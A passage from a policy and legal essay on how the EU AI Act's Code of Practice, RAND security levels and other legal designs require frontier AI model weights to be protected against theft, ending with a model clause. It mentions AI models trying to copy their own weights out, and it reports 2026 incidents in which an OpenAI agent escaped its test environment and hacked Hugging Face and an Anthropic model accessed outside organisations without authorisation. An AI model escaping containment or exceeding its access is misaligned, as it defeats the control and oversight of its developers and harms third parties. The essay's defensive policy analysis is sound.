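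The definition is also much stricter than the one the Commission gave the standards bodies for high-risk systems, which does not necessarily include the latest research. "State of the art" therefore requires more of a company protecting a frontier model than of one selling recruitment software. The difference is defensible because a frontier model could do more harm if misused, but it is easy to miss because both definitions belong to the AI Act's rules.

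Under Recital (a) of the Code, appropriate measures will "often" require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This comes close to making the state of the art a floor, and the exception is narrow because no security team can conclusively rule out theft. But "often" does not mean always, and the definition of "appropriate" still allows the lower grade, best practice.

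A provider that relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure must record why it chose it and, on request, show the record to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The record works like the hospital's half page on hardware-protected computation, except that the hospital could give cost as a reason. The Code contains a general principle of proportionality to systemic risk but no express defence based on cost.

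### The promises on security

In Commitment 6, signatories promise to adequately protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout the entire lifecycle, including development before a model reaches the market. The protection must keep the systemic risks arising from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. The Code specifies four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large groups of people or senior decision-makers, and humans losing control of a model.

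Each signatory then sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security must withstand. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". Insiders include employees, spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The goal must also take account of what the company's models can do now and are expected to do later.

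Appendix 4 of the Code lists the controls. The table gives the main ones for weights, with an example of what each could prevent.

| Control | Example of what it could prevent |
|---|---|
| A registry of every device and location that stores weights | A forgotten copy on an old test server |
| Encryption in storage and transport, where appropriate with at least 256-bit security and keys on a dedicated chip | A thief reading a stolen disk |
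| Decryption only into temporary memory, and confidential computing where appropriate | Malware reading the weights while the model runs |
| Access only for authorised people and software, with multi-factor authentication and a check at least every six months | Someone logging in with a former employee's account |
| Limits on how fast data can leave interfaces that have access to the weights | Bulk copying |
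| Background checks on staff who could reach the weights | A spy taking a job at the company |
| Sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems | A model copying its own weights to an outside server |

The limits on data flow are simple and surprisingly useful. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief can copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. If the company caps the connection at ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing it. The cap works only because weights are so large, and it would do little to protect a small file such as a list of passwords.

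Many of these controls are ordinary. The appendix also requires email filtering, software updates and strong passwords, which are not at the forefront of research. It requires multi-factor authentication but does not specify phishing-resistant login, so a signatory that used text-message codes would arguably meet the requirement.

Following the list would still not be enough, because the list is a minimum and the measures as a whole must meet the Security Goal. Ten professional criminals can set up a fake login page to steal credentials. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in its Model Report, the safety and security file it gives the AI Office.

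The Code also requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of secure storage, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The five days don't start if the signatory never notices the theft, which is another reason the registry and the alerts matter.

### RAND's levels and the ten professionals

The most widely used scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

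| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A single professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group of about ten professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's cyber forces, with about 100 people | A year | Up to $10 million |
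| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5, but only tenfold from SL3 to SL4. State attackers also have resources not counted in the budget, such as legal cover and access to telephone networks. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that any attempt would need help from national security agencies.

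The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) appears to have named SL3 as its target. The final Code has no such target. Instead, Samwald and colleagues define "non-state external threats" as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

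The outside attacker that every signatory must plan for is almost the same as RAND's SL3 attacker, with amounts in euros instead of dollars. The Code no longer calls its target SL3, but it mentions the RAND report as an example of guidance that providers can compare their security with.

The chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect them to this change. One plausible reason for the change is that naming a level would have made an EU text depend on a document that RAND, a foreign think tank, can revise. It might also have brought in RAND's detailed recommendations for SL3, whereas describing the attacker leaves providers freer to choose their defences.

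The standard is hard to apply to state attackers. The Code does not name them as part of the minimum, but a foreign intelligence service is surely an "expected threat actor" for a company with one of the world's most capable models. A provider that includes such a service in its Security Goal commits to withstanding it, which may be more than any provider can do. Leaving it out makes the goal achievable, but the provider can then expect the AI Office to question the omission.

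### How the duty rises

The Code fixes the attacker's budget at €1 million. If attacks get cheaper, that budget buys a more dangerous attack, and the provider has to improve its defences even though the Code has not changed.

Suppose that stealing a certain model's weights would cost €5 million today, five times the attacker's budget. If the cost falls by a factor of k every year, it will be 5/kᵗ million euros after t years. It reaches €1 million when kᵗ = 5, so the time until the theft becomes affordable is

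t = ln 5 / ln k

If the cost halves every year, k is 2 and t is about 2.3 years. The next table adds other rates and a better-protected model that would cost €50 million to steal. All these figures are illustrative.

| Yearly fall in attack cost | Theft costs €5 million today | Theft costs €50 million today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.0 years | 9.6 years |
| 2-fold | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 4-fold | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
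| 13-fold | 7.5 months | 1.5 years |

The thirteenfold rate represents an extreme case in which AI does nearly all of the attacker's work and the price of that AI falls very quickly. At this rate, a company that makes its weights ten times as expensive to steal delays attackers by less than 11 months. Doubling the cost of theft delays them by a year if costs halve annually, but by only about three months if costs fall thirteenfold annually.

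There seems to be no public record of what it costs to steal model weights, so nobody can say which row is closest to reality. The price of the HAWK attack is known, but it is a single price for one piece of mathematics and shows no trend. Brokers who buy unknown software flaws publish offers that are closer to market prices, and these have risen. Crowdfense, one of these brokers, offered at most $3 million for a way into a phone in 2019. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone, as manufacturers had made phones harder to break into.

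Those prices date from before AI models helped find the PHP flaws of October 2026, and phones are among the best-defended devices on the market. They are still a reason not to assume that attack costs always fall. Many thefts also depend on people, and while better software may well make it cheaper to deceive an engineer, it does not obviously make it cheaper to bribe one.

The wording of the definition could also slow the rise of the standard. An attacker has to be roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals. If €1 million one day buys enough AI to match a hundred of them, a provider could argue that an attacker with that budget no longer fits the definition. This would be a poor argument, because the attacker would by then be an "expected threat actor" in its own right, and signatories to the Code are to interpret its terms in light of their purpose.

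The duty can become stricter even if attacks do not get cheaper, because the Security Goal depends on what the models can do. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is worth more to a hostile state than one that writes good marketing copy, so the provider has to expect stronger attackers.

Signatories to the Code must reassess their safety and security framework at least once a year after placing a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their security measures have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. If a theft costs €5 million today and the cost halves each year, the provider should therefore act well before the 28 months are up.

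### What lowers the duty

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It also means that the duty to protect a particular model's weights can rise for a while and then disappear.

Suppose a model released on 1 January 2027 would cost €5 million to steal that day, and an open model overtakes it nine months later. If attack costs halve every year, the theft comes within the €1 million budget only in spring 2029, long after the exemption has begun. If costs fall thirteenfold a year, the theft comes within budget in mid-August 2027, while the duty still applies. The theft becomes affordable within those nine months only if costs fall more than about 8.5-fold a year.

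The company as a whole gets less relief than this suggests, because by October 2027 it will probably have a newer and more capable model to which the full duty applies. The standard keeps tightening for frontier models but stops tightening for older models as they fall behind.

The exemption has two weaknesses. First, the least cautious publisher can lower the standard for everyone, because releasing one dangerous model for download ends the commitment for all weaker models. Second, it is unclear what "inferior" means for a model that is worse than the open one at most tasks but better at, say, designing proteins. A provider would be unwise to rely on the exemption in that case, because Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exception and, under the Code's own objectives, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

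Signatories may also phase in security measures as a model becomes more capable. A half-trained model that can barely write a paragraph does not need the protection of a finished one. But training can improve a model quickly, so signatories have to prepare each stage before the model needs it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also acknowledges that signatories may need time to implement the cybersecurity measures because the Code was so new. That was a fair point in the summer of 2025, but it becomes weaker each year.

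### When the available defences are not enough

When defences lag behind attacks, the Code is stricter than the GDPR, which usually lets an organisation carry on. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment and for security measures that attackers might get around.

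Suppose a provider has decided to accept a 1% chance per year that an attacker covered by its Security Goal steals the weights, and a security review then puts the chance at 5%. The provider must reduce the risk before proceeding, even if it already uses the best products on the market. This resembles the permit rule in the Kalkar case.

Some of the steps listed in the Code would not help much against theft. A provider can restrict a model's licence or withdraw it from the market to stop customers from misusing it, but the weights can still be stolen. To make theft less likely, the provider would have to delete copies, give fewer people access, or move the weights to a more isolated system. Stopping training before the model becomes too dangerous for its level of security is probably the most effective step, though it is certainly the most expensive.

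The biggest difference from the nuclear case is who decides whether a risk is acceptable. At Kalkar a public authority decided, while the Code lets the company define an acceptable risk and judge whether its model meets the definition. A company that has spent heavily on training has a strong incentive to find that it does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them.

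### Who has signed, and what developers disclose

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, the chapter relevant to model weights. Meta refused to sign, and TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies.

Article 55(1)(d) binds providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market whether or not they have signed the Code. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on adherence to the Code. Providers that have not signed have to show in some other way that their protection is adequate. For those that publish their weights, as several Chinese developers do, protection against theft matters only until release.

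Developers disclose little about how they protect their weights. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. Anthropic was more specific about attackers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describing more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

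A signatory cannot exclude insiders in this way, because the Code requires every Security Goal to cover them. A company with Anthropic's 2025 safeguards would therefore need to strengthen them or show that its ordinary controls already protected against a disloyal senior researcher.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework links RAND's security levels to particular capabilities and recommends up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. It also warns that one company's precautions achieve much less if its competitors do not take them. The warning is right, because thieves will target whichever company is easiest to steal from, but companies could also use it as an excuse to delay their own precautions.

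Such statements would not settle much in court, because published frameworks mostly describe intentions and courts give more weight to practice. Companies have good reasons to keep the details secret, and the Code lets them remove sensitive information from public summaries. The AI Office receives the full reports, redacted only where national security law requires it, so for now it can judge whether the security is adequate much better than any outsider can.

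### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing the model, according to Euractiv's French-language *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies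 also received questions about copyright, so the number of requests is a poor guide to how many companies had to explain their security.

In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

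Both incidents are relevant to securing weights, although neither, as described, was a theft of weights. A model that can break out of a sandbox and into another company's systems might also be able to copy its own weights to an outside server, which is why Appendix 4 lists sandboxes among the protections against insiders. After these incidents, a provider would struggle to argue that it did not expect an AI model to be a threat.

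It is less certain that the Act applies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach in these cases. If an incident involves a model not yet on the market, the provider has an obvious defence in the exclusion for research and development. The Commission can answer that both companies, by signing the Code, promised to manage risks during development as well.

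In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. Like most of the GDPR cases, an investigation would begin after something had already gone wrong, and it could produce the first official view of what "adequate" protection means for a frontier model.

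## Writing a clause that rises with the threat

The AI Act requires "adequate" protection for the weights of the most capable models, but the AI Office has not yet explained what that means. Someone drafting a new law or an agreement between states could define the required protection more fully in the text. If attacks keep improving, the drafter's most important choice is what makes the requirement stricter over time.

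### Five designs

| Design | What makes the requirement rise | Who decides | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed security level | An amendment | The legislature, or the body that wrote the level | It goes out of date |
| Bare state of the art clause | Better defences | The developer first, a regulator or court later | The answer comes years late, and the clause requires too little when attacks are ahead |
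| Attacker defined by resources | Cheaper or better attacks | Whoever estimates what a theft would cost, usually the developer | Outsiders can't easily check the estimate |
| Published benchmark on a review cycle | A scheduled revision | A public authority, after consulting industry and others | Revisions come late, and exemptions weaken them |
| Rule against lowering protection | Nothing; it only preserves earlier rises | The developer, through its past choices | Developers avoid improvements they could never undo |

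Most real texts combine several of these.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, sets a fixed level of protection for the highest of RAND's five security grades. It cites US government documents on secure rooms, shielded enclosures and stray electromagnetic signals, one of them from 1992. Such requirements can remain valid for a long time because the physics of a shielded room does not change, whereas requirements for login software become outdated much faster.

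A law that simply requires "SL4" is ambiguous. The term could refer to the attackers in RAND's definition, who will probably be more capable in 2030 than they are now, or to the controls that RAND recommended in 2024, which will stay the same. The drafter should specify which.

A law can also raise its requirements in fixed stages. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes this for a related danger, secret tampering that makes an AI model serve the tamperer. The second of its three phases would add protection against routine operations by leading foreign intelligence agencies. Developers would know the later requirements in advance, but attackers might improve faster than the phases allow for.

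A bare "state of the art" clause is the easiest to draft, but it requires too little when attackers advance faster than defences, and courts are slow to settle what it requires. The Morele.net case was still before the courts in February 2026, more than seven years after the breach.

A clause that defines the attacker to be stopped raises the duty as attacks get cheaper, but the definition needs numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a security standard in which Anthropic lists the groups it means to stop, including hacktivists, organised criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources to devote to protection and no quantitative threshold that the measures must meet. Without a threshold, two inspectors could disagree about whether the same server room passes. The Code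 of Practice gives them a more specific test by describing an attacker with ten professionals and €1 million.

Rules against lowering protection are common in environmental law. EU air quality law, for instance, sets pollution limits that Member States must meet by a certain date and not exceed afterwards. The Paris climate agreement goes further, as each country's new plan is supposed to be more ambitious than its last. For weight security, such a rule should preserve the overall level of protection rather than each individual control. Otherwise a developer might have to keep an outdated cipher because replacing it looked like removing a safeguard.

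### How industrial emissions law updates its benchmark

The EU has long used benchmarks that are reviewed regularly. For example, its industrial emissions law covers large installations such as steelworks and power plants. According to ClientEarth's *Revised IED access to justice and enforcement* (2025), these installations account for around 20% of the EU's pollutant emissions to air by mass and about 40% of its greenhouse gas emissions.

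Each installation needs a permit, and its operator must apply the "best available techniques", a term whose definition already takes account of cost. The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), as amended in 2024, sets out how the benchmark is made and updated:

1. The European Commission organises an exchange of information between Member States, the industry, environmental and health groups and the European Chemicals Agency. They compare how existing plants perform and what the techniques cost. This may take up to four years.
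2. A permanent forum of Member States, industry and campaign groups gives its opinion on the draft.
3. The Commission adopts and publishes conclusions, which include the range of emissions that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques.
4. Within four years of publication, the local authority must reconsider the permit and update it if necessary, and the plant must comply with it.
5. The Commission aims to review each document every eight years.

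The authority sets a limit on emissions but may not prescribe a particular technique. The same approach would suit weight security, since a developer could choose its own defences as long as they stopped the attacker.

The directive also addresses the objection that a published benchmark for security would help thieves. Companies' confidential data go only to the Commission and to officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else sees anonymised figures. An AI authority could likewise publish which attackers developers must withstand and keep the test results secret.

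The timetable is much too slow for security. If a better technique appears just after the Commission publishes its conclusions, it may not be included until the next edition eight years later, and plants then have another four years to comply. Authorities can act sooner, for example when pollution is serious or safety requires other techniques, but a twelve-year delay is realistic. That is tolerable for industrial emissions because pollutants, unlike attackers, don't adapt to get past filters.

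The Code of Practice's chairs wanted a faster cycle. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called for regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", with input from independent experts. On that schedule, the first review would be due around July 2027. They also wanted continuous guidance from the AI Office between reviews and, only in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. They suggested creating a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI, because nobody in the Office had that job.

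The next table shows how far the cost of a theft could fall between one review and the deadline for complying with the next. The rates are illustrative, and the two faster cycles assume developers get six months to comply.

| Yearly fall in attack cost | Industrial emissions cycle (12 years) | Review every two years (2.5 years) | Annual review (1.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 130-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
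| 2-fold | 4,096-fold | 5.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4-fold | 17 million-fold | 32-fold | 8-fold |

An authority can use these figures to set a safety margin. Suppose the cost of carrying out a theft halves every year, and the authority never wants it to fall below €10 million. If it reviews the requirement every two years, it needs to require protection that would make a theft cost about €57 million at the time of each review. With an annual review, €28 million is enough.

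### What happened to the permits

In industrial emissions law, the benchmark has caused less trouble than applying it to individual plants. EcoPolitic's *3 main updates in the EU Directive on industrial pollution* reports that before the 2024 reform, authorities set permit limits at the lenient end of the published range. Authorities must now set the strictest limits the installation can achieve, and the operator must analyse whether it can meet the strict end of the range. Companies that break the rules can face penalties of at least 3% of their annual EU turnover, according to *Pollution*, the European Parliament's press release on the reform.

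Authorities can also grant exemptions where the cost is out of proportion to the environmental benefit. *Air Pollution as a Whole* (Bruno, 2024) discusses Maritsa-iztok 2, a Bulgarian power plant that burns very sulphurous coal. The benchmark required the plant to remove 98.32% of the sulphur, but in 2018 the authority let some of its units remove only 97%, which releases almost 1.8 times as much sulphur. Meeting the benchmark would have cost €156 million, compared with €20 million for the lower rate.

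The EU's Court of Justice limited such exemptions in 2023. It held that an authority must consider all sources of pollution together and refuse an exemption that would contribute to breaking legal air pollution limits, with some leeway where a proper air quality plan is in place. The air quality limits therefore still constrain emissions when an exemption relaxes the benchmark. Bruno also notes that the best available techniques already take economic considerations into account, so an exemption for cost counts them twice.

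The Ilva steelworks in Taranto, Italy, is a worse case. It employed about 11,000 people and harmed the health of local residents. When a judge ordered the seizure of the plant in 2012, the government passed a decree that let it keep running for 36 months while it carried out the measures in its permit. According to *Ilva and Others* (Kokott, 2023), the deadline then moved from December 2015 to August 2016, June 2017, September 2017 and, for some of the measures, August 2023. One of the decrees it describes treated the plan as carried out if the plant had met 80% of the requirements due by July 2015. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a state may not keep extending such deadlines when a plant seriously endangers health or the environment.

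A frontier AI developer could be in a similar position. A government that sees the company as a national champion will find it hard to stop a training run over a security requirement, particularly if the only visible harm so far is a bad test result. In Taranto, the deadline was pushed back by almost eight years even though people were already ill.

Legislatures can also reopen the rules. Member States had until July 2026 to put the reform into national law. That same year, the Council agreed its position on a package to simplify industrial emissions rules, according to Politis' *Council of EU Reaches Common Position on Simplifying Environmental Rules* (2026). Simpler rules are not necessarily weaker, but a drafter should not assume that a review can only tighten them.

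### Would developers hold back improvements?

A ratchet is a rule whose demands rise and do not fall back. Economists know one problem with such rules, the "ratchet effect", from Soviet planning. A factory that exceeded its target got a higher target the next year, so its manager had a reason to keep output below what the factory could produce. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a bigger reward now and more ambitious targets later.

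Suppose a developer could isolate its weights more strictly for €10 million a year. The extra protection is worth €15 million to the company this year, because it has an exceptionally valuable unreleased model, but would be worth only €6 million in each later year. If the company can stop after a year, it gains €5 million and goes ahead. If the measure becomes permanently compulsory, the company loses €4 million in each later year. After two of those years it is €3 million worse off than if it had done nothing, so it may leave the model less well protected in the year when protection matters most.

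The Code of Practice creates some risk of this, because the providers themselves decide what counts as "best practice". There are so few frontier developers that each has real influence over what it will later have to do, whereas one company's improvement would barely change the standard in an industry of hundreds. Frontier developers can also hold back without any agreement, because each can see that the others are not improving either.

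Theft harms the developer too, since it may lose customers to whoever runs the stolen weights. This gives it good reason to protect them even if the standard then rises, but it does not bear all the harm. Suppose a theft would cost the company €1 billion and everyone else €9 billion. A measure that cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth €10 million to the company and €100 million in total. If the measure costs €5 million, the company will buy it without any law. If it costs €30 million, the company will buy it only if it has to, and will not want it to become best practice.

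A leading developer might welcome a higher standard if it already meets that standard and its rivals would have to spend heavily to catch up. The Code's "state of the art" also includes research that no provider has adopted, so providers cannot keep that part of the standard low by doing nothing.

The evidence comes from other settings. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) studied firms that respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. The experiments produced substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when competition was introduced in the labour market. AI developers compete fiercely for customers, but that competition is different because a worker can leave an employer who raises the target, while a developer cannot change regulators without giving up the market. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020)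 also warns that tests in earlier research can find an effect where none exists. The Bulgarian and Italian cases don't help much, since they concern companies that failed to meet a standard, not companies that hid how well they could perform.

The effect is therefore plausible for weight security, but nobody seems to have measured it. The authority can guard against it with little effort by basing the standard on independent tests and research as well as on what developers do, and by letting developers experiment. Under the industrial emissions directive, a plant may test an emerging technique for up to 30 months with a temporary exemption from the normal limits. A developer could get a similar period to try a new control without having to keep it.

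### Agreements between states

States can agree on a duty that becomes stricter without renegotiation. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said in an advisory opinion that a state has a duty of due diligence when it sponsors a company that mines the deep seabed outside national waters. The state must do what it reasonably can to make the company follow the rules, but it does not guarantee that no harm will occur.

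ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) calls due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were once diligent enough may stop being so, for instance because of new scientific or technological knowledge. It also sets a stricter standard for riskier activities. Looking for minerals, for example, is generally less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, which is less risky than mining it.

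The same idea would work for AI. A state would owe more care over a finished frontier model than over a small prototype, and more in 2028 than in 2026 if attacks improve. *The recent ITLOS advisory opinion is a stringent call for due diligence* summarises a later opinion on greenhouse gases and the oceans. That opinion adds international standards and urgency to the relevant factors.

The seabed opinion also shows how a newer text can raise an older duty. The regulations on one type of mineral required only the "best technology" available to the contractor, while later regulations on another type required "best environmental practices". The Chamber held that the older text should normally be read in light of the newer one. But the same international authority had adopted both sets of regulations. A strict EU rule on model weights would not automatically change the treaty obligations of China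 or the United States.

Due diligence has the same weaknesses as a bare "state of the art" clause, and the lack of a regulator makes them worse. Each state judges its own conduct until another state brings a dispute, and by then the model weights may already have been stolen.

Most proposals for AI agreements are less specific about security than about computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have an international technical body monitor those above 10²². The body must "maintain robust security practices", a standard vaguer than "state of the art" because it refers neither to available technology nor to any attacker. The body could demand copies of the models it monitors, including finished ones, and would then hold weights from many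 developers in one place. The ban on larger runs would keep most of those models well below today's frontier, which limits the damage a theft could do, but the collection still warrants a more specific security standard.

The same draft is much more careful about its numerical limits. It explains that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cites a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That reasoning applies equally to security, and supports writing the clause in terms of an attacker with a stated budget.

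In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the computing limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each Council member, initially the United States and China, would have a veto. This default is bad for security because one state could end an urgent protection by withholding its consent. It would be safer to keep the change in force until the Council replaced it. However, some states might refuse to join on those terms, and it may be worth accepting a weaker treaty to get them to sign.

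*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require companies to tell their government how they protect their model weights. As risks rise, the protections "could become more codified and stricter", with RAND's levels as an example. This is a series of fixed levels, but nothing in the wording triggers the move from one level to the next. *New AI safety treaty paper out* announces a proposed treaty that would require information security audits above a threshold of computing power. Audits check compliance, so the treaty would still need one of the five designs as the standard to audit against.

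California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The developer must follow that framework and review it at least once a year. The law sets no level of protection, so the developer decides what to promise. It comes closest to a bare clause, since the framework must also explain how the developer incorporates standards and the industry's agreed best practices. It also contains a mild form of the rule against lowering protection, since a developer may weaken its framework but must publish the new version and justify any material change.

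### A model clause

The following clause is illustrative and not taken from any existing law. It defines the attacker by resources, sets a review cycle, and includes a limited rule against lowering protection. "Covered model" would need its own definition.

> 1. A developer shall protect the weights of a covered model so that no reference attacker is likely to copy them.
> 2. The authority shall publish the reference attackers and state their money, staff, time and access. It shall review them every year, and the minimum controls every two years, using independent tests and research as well as developers' practice. Developers shall comply within six months.
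> 3. If a new attack seriously weakens the minimum controls, the authority may change them with immediate effect. The change applies until the authority replaces it.
> 4. A developer may use other controls that protect the weights at least as well, and shall record its reasons. It may try an additional control for up to 18 months without having to keep it.
> 5. A developer that cannot comply with paragraph 1 shall inform the authority and shall neither train the model further nor make new copies of its weights until it can. The authority may grant one extension of up to three months and shall publish its reasons.
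> 6. Except under paragraph 4, a developer shall not lower the overall protection of the weights unless the authority confirms that anyone can already download a model at least as capable.

Paragraph 1 makes the duty rise between reviews. It uses "likely" rather than a percentage because no security test can distinguish a 1% chance of theft from a 2% chance. Because the paragraph does not mention cost, a developer cannot argue that stopping the attacker was too expensive, though it can still choose the cheapest defence that works.

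Paragraph 2 sets two different review periods because the two tasks take different amounts of time. Revising a few figures about attackers can take weeks, but a new list of controls needs consultation and testing, so the chairs' two-year period is reasonable. Giving the job to an authority prevents a handful of developers from defining the standard among themselves. This will work only if the authority can hire people who understand both AI and espionage, which is why the chairs also asked for far more staff and better pay at the AI Office.

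The emergency power in paragraph 3 is for events like the discovery of the PHP flaws, when an annual review would come too late. An authority could misuse this power to avoid consultation, so a legislature might want to let courts review each emergency change quickly.

Paragraph 4 keeps the list of controls from locking in today's technology, and the trial period reduces the ratchet effect. Eighteen months is a guess, but it should be long enough to find out whether a control works in daily use and short enough that nobody can call a permanent measure a trial.

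Developers will object most to paragraph 5, which covers the case where even the best defences on the market are not good enough. In that case, a bare "state of the art" clause would let the developer carry on. The draft allows only one short extension, in response to Taranto. A legislature can still override its own law, as Italy's did, but it would have to do so openly. In a treaty, the other states could object.

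The exception in paragraph 6 follows the Code of Practice, but the authority has to confirm that the exception applies. Otherwise a developer could compare its model with an open one on whichever test suited it.
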